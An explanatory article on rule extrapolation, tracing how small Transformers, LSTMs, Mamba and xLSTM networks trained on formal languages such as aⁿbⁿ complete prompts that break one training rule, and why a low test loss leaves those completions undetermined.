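# Rule extrapolation: how sequence models complete prompts that break the rules of their training data

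## What does it mean to complete a prompt that breaks the rules of the training data?

Rule extrapolation is a test of how sequence models generalise. Researchers train a model only on sequences that obey several rules at once, give it the beginning of a sequence that already breaks one of those rules, and check whether what the model adds still obeys the others. Most of the experiments use small neural networks and artificial languages of two or three letters, so anyone can check by counting whether a sequence obeys the rules. These networks are related to the larger ones behind chatbots, and the question of whether a model still follows the remaining rules is not specific to artificial languages.

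### From next-token prediction to a completion

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that takes the words so far and assigns a probability to every possible next word. In practice, the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In an artificial language, a token is normally one letter. The prompt is the text the model is given, and the completion is the text it adds, one token at a time. The network outputs a probability for each possible next token, then a program picks one, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text.

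Training uses the same predictions. At each position in a training sequence, the network's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is 0 for a probability of 1, about 0.69 for one half, and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. The training loss is the average penalty over the training sequences, and training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce it. The test loss is the same average over new sequences from the same source. A low test loss means that the network predicts well on sequences like those it was trained on. It does not measure how the network completes rule-breaking prompts, because none of the test sequences begins with one.

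*On Next-Token Prediction in LLMs* (2025) points out that a separate decoding algorithm has to turn a model's next-token probabilities into a sequence. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so the same prompt always yields the same completion. Random sampling draws each token in proportion to its probability, so the completion varies from run to run. Jurafsky and Martin report that sampling is the usual choice for large language models because greedy text tends to be generic and repetitive. The main experiments on rule extrapolation use greedy decoding, so there is exactly one completion to grade for each prompt.

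The vocabulary also includes an end-of-sequence token. Generation stops when the model produces it, and the string up to that point is the model's answer. The stopping point matters for rules about counting, because a string with equal numbers of a's and b's loses that balance if the model adds another letter.

Four kinds of network for next-token prediction recur in this subject. The LSTM (long short-term memory network), from 1997, reads a sequence one token at a time and uses learned gates to update a fixed-size memory. The Transformer, from 2017, uses a mechanism called attention to weigh all the earlier tokens directly at each position, without a running memory of that sort. Mamba, a state space model from 2023, drops attention and again carries a state from token to token, with updates that depend on the token just read. The xLSTM, from 2024, extends the LSTM with matrix memory cells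 and new kinds of gate.

### Formal languages and exact zeros

A formal language is a set of strings over a fixed alphabet, with exact rules for what belongs to it. Programming languages are formal languages, and so is the set of all strings of a's and b's that start with b. In 1956 the linguist Noam Chomsky sorted formal languages into four classes of increasing complexity. The experiments on rule extrapolation use languages from the three simplest classes.

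A regular language is one that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise. One example is the set of strings that start with b and contain an even number of a's. A machine reading such a string only has to store whether the first letter was b and whether the count of a's so far is odd or even, however long the string is. Context-free languages can require memory that grows with the string. The standard example is aⁿbⁿ, a block of a's followed by an equally long block of b's (`ab`, `aabb`, `aaabbb` and so on). The machine has to track how many a's it has read, which it can do with a stack by adding one mark for each a and removing one for each b. Adding a third block of the same length gives aⁿbⁿcⁿ, which is context-sensitive. A single stack is not enough for this language, because matching the b's against the a's empties the stack before the c's arrive.

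In *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) left the fourth class, the recursively enumerable languages, out of their experiments because it needs a machine with an infinite tape. They also caution that Chomsky's ranking comes from computational linguistics, and that a language's place in it may be unrelated to how hard the language is for a neural network to learn.

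Formal languages give "out-of-distribution" an exact meaning. The training distribution is the probability distribution that generates the training sequences, and its support is the set of sequences with non-zero probability. A prompt is only the beginning of a sequence, so its probability requires a separate definition. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) defines the prefix probability of a string in the usual way, as the probability that a complete string drawn from the distribution begins with it.

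Mészáros and colleagues trained on all 128 strings of the language aⁿbⁿ that are up to 256 letters long. If these strings are equally likely, the prefix `aa` has probability 127/128, since every string except `ab` begins that way. The prefix `aab` has probability 1/128, since only `aabb` begins that way, and `bbaab` has probability zero, since no string does. The probability of a next letter is the probability of the prefix with that letter added, divided by the probability of the prefix without it. After `aab`, the letter b therefore has probability (1/128)/(1/128), or 1. After `bbaab`, the same division is 0/0, so the training distribution doesn't determine the next letter, though a trained network will still output one.

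Nobody can do this calculation for English, because the support of a web-scale corpus is unknown and a strange prompt usually has a tiny probability rather than zero.

### The test, worked through on aⁿbⁿ

Two rules define the language aⁿbⁿ. R1 requires the string to have as many a's as b's, and R2 requires all the a's to come before all the b's. Each rule alone allows many more strings. For example, `baba` obeys only R1, and `abbb` obeys only R2. The training data contain neither, because the support of the training distribution is the set of strings that obey both rules.

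An ordinary prompt is `aab`. Adding one b gives `aabb`, which obeys both rules, and a well-trained network should have learned to do this. The prompt `bbaab` already breaks R2, because two a's come after a b and no later letter can change that. The model can still satisfy R1. The prompt has two a's and three b's, so adding one a and then the end-of-sequence token gives `bbaaba`, which has three of each and counts as a success. If the model adds b instead, the result is `bbaabb`, with two a's and four b's, and it has failed. A network that relied only on the most recent letters would make this mistake, because the prompt ends in `aab` and the letter after an opening `aab` in the training data is always b.

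A prompt is in-distribution if some completion would make the whole string obey both rules, R1 and R2, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if no completion would. In the central case, no completion can satisfy R2 (the broken rule), but some can still satisfy R1 (the kept rule). The model extrapolates R1 if the prompt and its completion together obey R1.

A string can permanently break the order rule partway through, but not the equal-counts rule, because adding enough letters always makes the counts equal again. The test needs one rule of each kind, and the regular language described earlier also has both. A string that starts with a has permanently broken the rule that it must start with b, but it can still end up with an even number of a's.

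Mészáros and colleagues also check whether a model still follows R2 in what it adds, even though the whole string can no longer comply. They use the most lenient check available, which applies R2 to the completion alone. For example, if a model completes the prompt `abbb` with `aa`, the completion passes because it contains no a after a b, although the full string `abbbaa` breaks R2. If the model adds `abaa` instead, the completion fails because an a follows a b within those four letters. Both full strings satisfy R1, with three of each letter in the first and four of each in the second, so the lenient check distinguishes two completions that R1 does not.

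| Prompt | Completion | Whole string | R1 on the whole string | R2 on the completion alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `aab` | `b` | `aabb` | obeyed | obeyed |
| `bbaab` | `a` | `bbaaba` | obeyed | obeyed |
| `bbaab` | `b` | `bbaabb` | broken | obeyed |
| `abbb` | `aa` | `abbbaa` | obeyed | obeyed |
| `abbb` | `abaa` | `abbbabaa` | obeyed | broken |

The prompt `abbb` has not yet broken R2, since its letters are in the right order. But it has too many b's, and any a added to balance them would come after a b. A continuation can therefore satisfy either rule, but not both. An undated working note, *Solomonoff-like rule extrapolation in a simple programming language*, counts a prompt as normal only if a single continuation would satisfy both rules. The note then proposes a looser score than Mészáros and colleagues use, under which a completion succeeds if the whole string obeys at least one rule.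 A model that stopped immediately on `abbb` would pass under this score because the string obeys R2, though it would fail if scored on R1.

This complication affects few prompts in practice. For aⁿbⁿ, the test prompts are all 256 strings of eight a's and b's. Only five can be extended into a string of the language, the ones that have at least four a's, all before any b. Of the 251 OOD prompts, 247 have an a after a b, and only four are of the `abbb` type.

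Two features of the scoring affect how to interpret a result. First, 69 of the 251 OOD prompts are already balanced, with four a's and four b's in the wrong order. A model that only emitted the end-of-sequence token would therefore score about 27% on R1, and it would score perfectly on the lenient check, since an empty completion cannot put an a after a b. Second, Mészáros and colleagues count only completions that reach an end-of-sequence token within 300 tokens. This is reasonable, because a string cut off at the limit has no final count to check, but the score then leaves out a model's failures to stop.

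The test counts `bbaaba` as correct because it keeps the rule that can still be kept, equal numbers of `a`s and `b`s. Nothing in the training data implies that this rule should still hold once the order rule is broken. Mészáros and colleagues concede that they had no principle from which to derive this behaviour, and that they chose to study it because it appears rational, or at least desirable.

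### Where the idea came from

Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues introduced rule extrapolation in *Position* (May 2024) to support their argument that some of the most useful qualities of large language models do not follow from low test loss and need a separate explanation. They needed models that behaved differently even though no amount of ordinary testing could tell them apart. Prompts with a probability of exactly zero make this possible without approximation, and aⁿbⁿ has such prompts. Their example was `abaa`, and they asked whether a trained Transformer would still make the numbers of a's and b's equal. It did so more often than chance. When prompts are only very improbable, as in realistic text, the argument requires approximations, and they treated that case separately.

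The phrase "rule extrapolation" already appears in that paper as the name of one of three case studies, which covered one language and one kind of network. In September 2024, Mészáros and colleagues made it a test in its own right. They gave it a general definition and applied it to six languages and five kinds of model: the four networks described above and a simple linear model for comparison. They partly wanted to find out whether the Transformer deserves the credit it commonly gets for handling unfamiliar prompts. That is hard to establish with large collections of real text, because it is hard even to say which prompts are unfamiliar.

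The five people who wrote the September paper had all worked on the May one too, so the definition and the first measurements come from a single group. Three of them, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), later applied the test to chess in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*. They got their exact zeros differently, by deleting certain kinds of position from the training data before they trained the network.

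## How does rule extrapolation differ from interpolation and from other tests of generalisation?

A prompt with zero probability is certain to be new to the network, but the network may not need a rule to complete it. It might do well enough by matching the prompt to the most similar training sequence and continuing in the same way. Researchers usually call this interpolation, but they also use the word for two other things, and a claim that is true of one can be false of the others.

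### Three meanings of interpolation

In the debate over what language models learn, interpolation means predicting a new case from its similarity to training cases. The simplest example is a nearest-neighbour method, which stores the training cases, finds the one closest to the new case and returns the same answer. A rule extrapolation test has to exclude interpolation as an explanation before a pass can count as evidence that the model has learned a rule.

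The second meaning is geometric. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) defines interpolation as prediction at a new point inside the convex hull of the training points, and extrapolation as prediction anywhere else. The convex hull is the smallest region without dents that contains all the points, so for three points on a sheet of paper it is a triangle. With many dimensions, new points almost never fall inside the hull. If points are spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, a new point is likely to fall inside only when there are more than roughly 2^(d/2)/d training points, which is about 11 trillion for d = 100. By this definition, nearly every prediction on images or text is extrapolation.

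The geometric meaning of extrapolation is not useful for strings of a's and b's. If a is 0 and b is 1, every eight-letter string is a corner of an eight-dimensional cube, and no corner lies in the hull of the others. Any unseen string would therefore count as extrapolation, whether it was `aaaabbbb`, which obeys both rules of aⁿbⁿ, or `bbaabbab`, which doesn't. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, objected to the geometric meaning for other reasons. He compressed the internal activity of image classifiers to a few dimensions, with little loss of accuracy, and found that most test images were then inside the hull of the training images. But being inside the hull had no obvious relation to whether the classifier was right. Closeness to training images was a better predictor of correct classification.

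In the third meaning, used in *Fit without fear* (Belkin, 2021), interpolation is fitting the training data exactly, noise included. Large networks can do this in many ways, and only some of the resulting networks predict new data well. A network is in the "interpolation regime" when its training loss has reached zero or, more generally, its minimum. On aⁿbⁿ the minimum is above zero, because after `aa` the next letter is sometimes a and sometimes b. Reizinger and colleagues contrast the interpolation regime with the saturation regime, in which the test loss has reached its minimum too. A network in the interpolation regime may or may not complete `bbaab` correctly, so interpolation in this sense is not an alternative to rule extrapolation.

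### A new prompt with familiar parts

Whether a model can correctly complete a zero-probability prompt by similarity to its training strings depends on how similarity is measured. The prompt `bbaab` needs one more a to equalise the counts. The only five-letter openings in the aⁿbⁿ training strings are `aaaaa`, `aaaab` and `aaabb`. The closest letter by letter is `aaaab`, which differs from the prompt in two places and continues with `bbb`. Copying that continuation gives the wrong answer, `bbaabbbb`, which has two a's and six b's.

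The prompt `aabab` also has zero probability. Swapping its third and fourth letters gives `aaabb`, which continues with a single b, and adding that b to the original prompt gives `aababb`, with three of each letter. A method that ignores letter order and looks up a training string that begins with the same counts would therefore satisfy R1 here, using only memorised strings and no rule about equal numbers. It would succeed on 158 of the 251 OOD prompts of eight letters (63%), those with at least as many a's as b's. It would find no match for the other 93, because no training string begins with more b's than a's. Success on these harder prompts, such as `bbaab` among the five-letter ones, is therefore better evidence than the overall score that a model isn't relying on similarity to training strings.

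People also use similarity to improve language models. Cen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models*, randomly alter the text so far, for instance by inserting synonyms, and have the model predict the next token from the altered version. This improved predictions on text outside the training data, because an unfamiliar beginning often resembles a familiar one. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) warns that a benchmark close to the training data may measure only tolerance of small changes. It cites experiments in which small Transformers coped with slight departures from their training data but did much worse on larger ones.

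A stronger design uses test prompts for which the familiar pattern gives the wrong answer. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) trained models on data in which certain tokens tended to fill certain roles, then reversed those assignments in the test prompts. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens and two rules, models trained with the strongest bias failed the reversed test. Models with a larger vocabulary passed at every level of bias, so the variety of the training data mattered. The models that passed could still have relied on other similarities between the test prompts and the training data.

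### A task on which similarity must fail

Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, built a task on which similarity provably gives the wrong answer. It uses a cellular automaton, a row of cells that are each 0 or 1 and all change together, step by step, according to a fixed rule. The new value of a cell depends on the cell and its two neighbours. It is 1 if an odd number of the three are 1, and 0 otherwise. This is the exclusive-or function, XOR, applied to three bits. Three bits have eight possible patterns, so a table with eight entries states the whole rule.

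Gray withheld one entry by making the training loss skip the cell's next value wherever the chosen pattern occurred, at any step, so the network was never corrected on it. Suppose the pattern is 111, for which the right answer is 1. The three patterns that differ from it in one bit (011, 101 and 110) all give 0. The three that differ in two bits give 1, and 000, which differs in all three, gives 0. In an equal vote among the other seven patterns, the wrong answer wins four to three. Giving closer patterns more weight doesn't help. If w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the weights at distances one, two and three, the right answer gets 3w₂ and the wrong one gets 3w₁ + w₃. Since w₁ is at least as large as w₂, the right answer can at best tie. The same happens whichever entry is missing, because changing any one bit flips the result. Gray gives similar proofs for several standard methods, including Gaussian processes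 and random forests.

A two-layer Transformer could nevertheless recover the entry. It predicted four steps in a row, using its predicted probabilities at each step as the input to the next. A wrong value for the withheld pattern therefore caused errors in later predictions for neighbouring cells, which the training loss did count. After 50 passes through the training data, only 8 of 80 runs had succeeded, meaning they had at least 70% accuracy on the withheld pattern. Gray then increased training to 220 passes for the six patterns with no successful runs, and 47 of 60 runs succeeded. All ten runs succeeded for four of these patterns, while three runs succeeded for one of the others and four for the last. The best networks reached 100% accuracy.

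Feedback from later steps seems to have made this possible. Gray compared training methods on a different automaton, with a five-cell neighbourhood and 8 of its 32 entries withheld. Mean accuracy on the withheld entries was 96.7% when the predicted probabilities were passed along unrounded, 65.5% when the program first rounded them to 0 or 1, and 63.1% when the network predicted only a single step. Always guessing the most common answer gives 62.5%.

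Gray examined two networks that had reached 100% on the three-cell rule. He fitted a polynomial to their outputs and found large terms for combinations of bits, as XOR requires. But a polynomial with eight coefficients can fit any outputs for the eight patterns exactly, so this result mainly confirms that the answers are right. Tests on the layers give better evidence of the mechanism. The correct answer for the withheld pattern could be read after the second layer (100%) but not after the first (0%), and disabling the second layer reduced accuracy to zero. Gray concludes that the networks compute XOR, but does not claim that theirs is the only circuit that could.

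In Gray's task, unlike with `bbaab`, the training data determine the missing answer. Gray checked this with an equation solver, which could never determine the withheld values from one step of the automaton but always could from two. In aⁿbⁿ, how a network completes `bbaab` has no such effect on its predictions for the training strings.

Gray's second experiment uses more ordinary training. The network receives five integers from 0 to 63. The first four satisfy an equation of the form (a ∘ b) • c = d, and the network has to identify the two operations and apply them to the fifth number. There are seven possible operations, such as AND, OR and shifting the bits to the left, which make 49 ordered pairs. Gray trained the network on 48 pairs, tested it on the missing one, and repeated this for each pair in turn.

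| Method | Accuracy on the withheld pair |
|---|---|
| Transformer | mean 41.8%, from 9.2% to 73.2% depending on the pair |
| Kernel ridge regression | mean 4.3%, at most 18.2% |
| Nearest neighbours | 0% |
| Simple feed-forward network | 0% |

Writing out the intermediate results mattered. For XOR followed by OR, accuracy fell from 73.2% to 29.1% when the network had to name the operations without them. The baselines that relied on similarity failed, but this does not prove that similarity must fail. Another baseline reconstructed each operation separately from the 48 known pairs and then tried all the combinations. It scored at least 99% on each of the seven pairs for which Gray lists results, which suggests how much the Transformer missed.

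Gray's result refutes the claim that a Transformer can only predict by similarity, since one counterexample is enough, and large language models are built from the same components. Gray also constructs weights by hand with which a single Transformer block computes any rule on three cells. But a network that can represent a rule may not learn it in training, as the failed runs show. In addition, Gray deliberately prevented the model from succeeding by similarity, the easier strategy. In ordinary text, similarity often gives the right answer, so training puts less pressure on a model to go beyond it, and the consequences of a wrong guess are noisier than in an automaton. The result shows that rule extrapolation by a Transformer is possible in principle, but Gray says himself that it doesn't show that any particular language model works this way. Experiments would have to determine how often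 Transformers extrapolate rules.

### Longer strings

Other tests of generalisation also use prompts that the training data could not have produced. The table shows how these tests would look for aⁿbⁿ. The compositional version is hypothetical.

| Test | Training strings | Prompt | Correct completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length generalisation | aⁿbⁿ, up to 128 of each letter | 200 a's and one b | 199 b's |
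| Compositional generalisation | some marked "equal" that obey R1, others marked "ordered" that obey R2 | both marks, then `aab` | `b` |
| Rule extrapolation | aⁿbⁿ, up to 128 of each letter | `bbaab` | `a` |

Tests of length generalisation keep the rules the same and make the input longer. A prompt with 200 a's has zero probability in training, just like `bbaab`, but it breaks neither rule, and the completion can satisfy both. A model could pass the test by continuing a familiar procedure for longer.

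*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) recounts a conjecture that Transformers generalise to longer strings on exactly those languages that have a short program in RASP-L, a small programming language modelled on the Transformer's operations. Later work proved a version of this for a related language, C-RASP, under idealised training. C-RASP programs count how many earlier positions meet some condition. Both rules of aⁿbⁿ can be written this way, since R1 compares two counts and R2 requires the number of a's with a b before them to be zero. The theory therefore suggests that Transformers can generalise to longer strings of aⁿbⁿ. It doesn't predict how they handle `bbaab`, because two programs can agree on correct strings of every length and still differ on a string that is out of order.

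The theory is also incomplete within its own domain. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, compared seven theories with the behaviour of trained Transformers and found that none accounted for all the successes and failures. Different tasks needed different positional encodings, which represent each token's position in the sequence. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, show that training on longer strings can be exponentially more efficient than training on more strings.

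Length generalisation can depend on what other tasks a model learns. Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Extrapolation by Association*, trained small Transformers to add numbers written with their digits in reverse order. Networks trained only on additions of up to 16 digits did poorly on longer ones. Networks trained on both these additions and a related task with up to 32 digits, such as subtraction, could often add numbers of about that length too. Pairing addition with an unrelated task, copying the first number, gave no such benefit, so longer inputs alone did not cause the improvement. The effect varied considerably between runs that differed only in their starting weights. It was strongest when the two training lengths were within a factor of two of each other, and it was associated with the two tasks using the same attention heads, the units that select which earlier tokens to draw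 on.

Pretraining on ordinary text helped in a similar way. Cai and colleagues took versions of SmolLM-360M, a small public language model, from various stages of its pretraining and trained each one on addition and on finding paths through mazes. Versions from later stages did better on longer problems.

The networks trained on aⁿbⁿ had no helper task. An equivalent would be a second language with equal numbers of a's and b's in any order. Some of its strings would begin with `bbaab`, so the network would have seen examples that follow the kept rule but break the other. Without that language, a network has to complete `bbaab` after training only on strings that follow both rules, whereas a network can succeed at longer additions by learning from a related task that covers the missing lengths. A result on one test is therefore weak evidence about the other. Gray similarly accepts that Transformers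 often fail on longer inputs but treats this as a limitation specific to length.

### From the combination back to the rules

Mészáros and colleagues class rule extrapolation as a kind of compositional generalisation, since each language is made up of several rules. But the usual compositional test asks a model to combine familiar parts in a new way, whereas rule extrapolation breaks one rule and tests whether the model still follows the others. In a typical compositional example from *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026), a model learns from "jump twice after run" and "run and turn left", and is tested on "jump twice and turn left". Gray's operator experiment is also a test of this usual type, because each operation in the withheld pair appears in other pairs.

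In compositional tests, new combinations are often longer than the training examples, so a failure may be due to length rather than recombination. *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* (2026) therefore separates productivity (coping with longer inputs) from systematicity (recombining familiar parts). It reports failures of both kinds in networks trained on many small tasks so that they could learn new ones from examples. Rule extrapolation avoids this confusion because the prompts can be much shorter than the training strings.

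Some studies have also tested whether learning a whole task helps a model with its parts. Thomm, Camposampiero and colleagues (2024), in *Limits of Transformer Language Models on Learning to Compose Algorithms*, trained a Transformer only on a complete task, which involved jumping between matching words and writing down their neighbours. They then taught it one of the sub-tasks. It learned faster than an untrained network, so it had probably picked up something relevant, but it still needed between 25,000 and 50,000 examples to reach full accuracy. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, found that going from whole to parts was easier than going from parts to whole. They gave language models further training on operations such as inserting and deleting items in a list. Practice on sequences of operations mostly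 preserved or improved performance on single operations, while practice on single operations did not reliably help with sequences.

We shouldn't expect the same of `bbaab`. A model that carries out "insert, delete, insert" performs each insertion as a separate step, and a wrong insertion usually makes the final answer wrong. R1 and R2 are conditions on the same string rather than separate steps, and every training string meets both. This also differs from the setup in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), where two rival rules gave the same answers throughout training and the test showed which one a network had learned. With aⁿbⁿ, both rules are correct, and a network can predict every training string without representing them separately. For example, it could count the opening a's and then count down to zero as the b's arrive. That procedure works for every string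 in the language but doesn't specify how to continue a string that starts with b.

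## Why does a perfect test score leave these completions undetermined?

The training data for aⁿbⁿ don't determine how a network should complete `bbaab`. The test loss doesn't determine this either, because its calculation doesn't use the model's probabilities after `bbaab`.

### Which probabilities enter the test loss

A language model gives a probability for the next token after any prefix, and multiplying these conditional probabilities along a string gives the probability of the whole string. For example, the probability of `ab` is the probability of `a` at the start, times the probability of `b` after `a`, times the probability of the end-of-sequence token after `ab`. The probabilities of whole strings determine the conditional probabilities only after prefixes that begin some training string, because for any other prefix the calculation gives 0/0.

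Mészáros and colleagues illustrate this with two binary variables, X₁ and X₂, where X₁ is always 1. Suppose two models both assign probability 1 to X₁ = 1 and predict X₂ correctly after it. After X₁ = 0, one model assigns probability 1 to X₂ = 0, while the other assigns probability 1 to X₂ = 1. The two models' probabilities still match for each of the four possible pairs, because each model multiplies its prediction after X₁ = 0 by zero. No amount of data could show which prediction is right, because X₁ = 0 never occurs.

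The test loss inherits this blind spot. Measured over whole strings, it is the entropy of the training distribution, which no model can reduce, plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the training distribution P and the model's distribution Q:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(s) log [P(s)/Q(s)]

The sum is over the strings s to which P gives non-zero probability, and it is zero exactly when Q matches P on all of them. For each such string, Q(s) is a product of conditional probabilities after the prefixes of s. Those prefixes all have non-zero probability under P because s begins with them. The model's probabilities after `bbaab` appear in none of these products, so changing them does not change the loss.

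This is the core argument of *Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization* (2024), the position paper in which Reizinger and colleagues introduced rule extrapolation. They call a property of a model non-identifiable if two models can fit the training distribution equally well but differ in that property.

### Programs that agree on every correct prefix

Two short programs illustrate the argument. Program A adds b's while the a's outnumber the b's, then stops. Program B finds the position p of the first b and adds b's until the string is 2(p − 1) letters long. On `aab`, A counts two a's and one b, so it adds one b. B finds the first b at position 3, so it also adds one b, to reach 2(3 − 1) = 4 letters. The programs agree on every correct prefix that contains a b, because the first b in aⁿbⁿ is always at position n + 1 and the full string is 2n letters long.

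Before the first b, several continuations are correct, and both programs can copy the training probabilities. With 128 equally likely strings, the probability of a b after k opening a's is 1/(129 − k). Each program then gives each training string a probability of 1/128, so both have the lowest possible loss, log 128, or about 4.85 per string.

A and B complete `abaa` differently. A counts three a's and one b, then adds two b's to produce `abaabb`, which is balanced. B finds the first b at position 2, sets a target length of two, and adds nothing because the string is already longer, so its result has three a's and one b.

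Program A doesn't fully implement R1 either, since it never adds an `a`. On `bbaab` it stops immediately, leaving the string one `a` short. A third program, C, adds whichever letter there are fewer of. The table compares all three programs on the 251 eight-letter OOD prompts that Mészáros and colleagues used.

| Program | `aab` | `abaa` | `bbaab` | R1 accuracy on the 251 OOD prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
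| A | `aabb` | `abaabb` | `bbaab` | 63% |
| B | `aabb` | `abaa` | `bbaab` | 27% |
| C | `aabb` | `abaabb` | `bbaaba` | 100% |

A fourth program could match A on correct prefixes but make the string unbalanced for all other prefixes, and so score zero. All four programs would have the same perfect test loss.

Every training string is twice as long as its opening block of a's, and every training string has equal numbers of a's and b's. The data support both statements equally, so they don't show that B has learned a coincidence and C has learned the rule. People chose to write down the second statement as R1, but the network never receives that description.

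Huszár makes the argument in terms of software contracts in the working note *Solomonoff-like rule extrapolation in a simple programming language*. A contract specifies what must be true of a program's output (the postcondition) whenever its input meets a certain condition (the precondition). Here the precondition is that some continuation of the prompt satisfies both rules. If it holds, the program must eventually stop, and the prompt and its completion together must satisfy both rules. A, B and C all fulfil this contract. For `bbaab` the precondition is false, so a program that fulfils the contract may output anything or run forever. Knowing that a program fulfils the contract is therefore not enough to tell which program it is.

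The contract accepts any valid completion, while a model with minimal loss must also give each valid completion the right probability. This extra requirement applies only to prompts that meet the precondition, so it doesn't distinguish A from B.

### The same architecture with different completions

A Transformer's design might have prevented it from behaving like some of these programs. Reizinger and colleagues tested this by training Transformers on aⁿbⁿ in three ways, with 20 random seeds, and giving them prompts of eight letters. They trained one group in the ordinary way. For the other two, they added a second loss term that applied only to completions of eight-letter OOD prompts. The helpful version of this term pushed the network towards completions that obey R1, and the poisoned version pushed it away from them.

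| Training | Test loss | R1 accuracy on OOD prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0215 | 43.7% |
| With the helpful term | 0.0199 | 83% |
| With the poisoned term | 0.0223 | 0% |

The first row measures extrapolation, showing where training ends up when the loss favours neither outcome. The networks in the second and third rows were trained on the kind of prompt used in the test, so those rows don't measure extrapolation, but they do show that one architecture can combine a low test loss with almost any R1 accuracy.

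The three losses differ slightly, and their order matches the order of the accuracies, so the loss might carry some information about rule extrapolation. The later comparison of architectures by Mészáros and colleagues counts against this. On the same language, the LSTM, Mamba and xLSTM reached a lower test loss than the Transformer (0.019 against 0.022) but obeyed R1 less often on OOD prompts.

The result of ordinary training also needs a suitable baseline. Reizinger and colleagues call it better than chance, but their chance level is the score of untrained networks, which was zero and so easy to beat. If their prompts were the same 251 strings, a model that always stopped at once would score 27%. Ordinary training gave scores from 33.9% to 62.9%, all above that. The highest matches the score program A would get, 158 out of 251. This may be a coincidence, because a network could reach the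 same total by completing a different set of prompts correctly, but it is a reason not to assume that the best networks had learned something like program C.

### The saturation regime and inductive bias

Reizinger and colleagues argue that theory should focus on the saturation regime, where the test loss has reached its minimum and can no longer explain why one model behaves better than another. The term comes from *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2022), which defines it as the regime in which a model's predicted probabilities equal the true ones.

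The aⁿbⁿ networks are close to this regime. The minimum loss is 4.85 per string, while the losses of about 0.02 published by Mészáros and colleagues are averages per token and include padding, the filler tokens that bring shorter strings up to a common length. If the average is over 257 predictions per string (256 letters and the end-of-sequence token), the minimum is 4.85/257, or about 0.0189 per token. The LSTM, Mamba and xLSTM are at that minimum to the precision reported. The Transformer, at 0.022, is above it by about 0.8 per string.

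Liu and colleagues trained masked language models, which predict a hidden word from the words on both sides of it, on artificial text whose true probabilities they could calculate. They then measured how useful the models were for other tasks, such as identifying a phrase's grammatical category. They found three ways to change performance on these tasks while keeping the loss nearly the same and close to its minimum. Models improved when training continued after the loss had stopped falling, and larger models did better than smaller ones. Models trained with an extra objective designed to harm later performance did worse, much like the poisoned Transformers.

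The comparison of sizes is the most informative because a large network could reproduce a small one exactly, for instance by setting its spare weights to zero. It would then have the same loss and the same poorer performance. Training didn't produce that solution, so something other than the loss must have influenced the result. Liu and colleagues proved that, among solutions with minimal loss, the usual training algorithm (stochastic gradient descent) tends towards flatter ones, where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. In their experiments, flatter models also did better on the other tasks.

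Those tasks used text from the training distribution and involved some further training, so flatness may not explain completions of `bbaab`. Liu and colleagues also said in 2022 that reaching the saturation regime on real large-scale data was computationally infeasible. Reizinger and colleagues use the same form of reasoning. A, B and C fit the training data equally well, yet ordinary training produces balanced completions more often than ending every completion immediately would. The preference must therefore come from the learner's inductive bias, which includes the architecture, the starting weights and the training algorithm.

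I find no gap in that inference for aⁿbⁿ, but it doesn't identify the component responsible.

The solution that a learner's bias favours can also depend on the training data. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) studied how a language model's loss on one dataset relates to its loss on others. The choice of pretraining data determined this relationship, while model size, training settings and even switching from a Transformer to Mamba generally made little difference. These results are average losses on text, so they don't contradict the large differences between architectures on aⁿbⁿ, but they are a reason not to attribute everything to architecture.

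The information available at each step can also affect how a model handles unfamiliar problems. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) compares models that handle subproblems separately with models that write out their reasoning as one continuous text. Given enough data, the two do equally well on familiar kinds of problem. Their results differ on unfamiliar ones, because access to the whole text can make a wrong rule easier to describe than the intended one. This resembles the choice between B and C, which depends on which procedure is easier for the learner to find. Mészáros and colleagues had already formalised such a preference in 2024, as a prior that favours short programs.

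### When probabilities are small but not zero

The argument for aⁿbⁿ only requires the training distribution to give the prompt zero probability, whatever probability the model gives it. So the argument still holds for a trained Transformer, which gives even `abaa` some small probability because real networks never output a probability of exactly zero.

A low loss does limit how often a model produces incorrect strings overall. The undated note *PCFG vs LLM* derives the limit by splitting the model's distribution into two parts. Let q be the total probability that the model gives to correct strings, and let Q_G be its distribution over those strings alone. Then

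KL(P‖Q) = −log q + KL(P‖Q_G)

The last term cannot be negative, so q is at least e^(−KL). If the divergence is 0.01, at least 99% of the strings a model generates from scratch are correct. The Transformer's excess loss of about 0.8 per string guarantees only about 45%. This is the worst case, and the Transformer completed every in-distribution prompt correctly with greedy decoding.

The bound limits the total probability of incorrect strings but not how the model divides it among them. Suppose a model gives the prefix `abaa` a probability of one in a million. It could put nearly all of that on `abaabb`, or nearly all of it on stopping at `abaa`. It would complete the prompt correctly in the first case and incorrectly in the second, but the loss would be the same.

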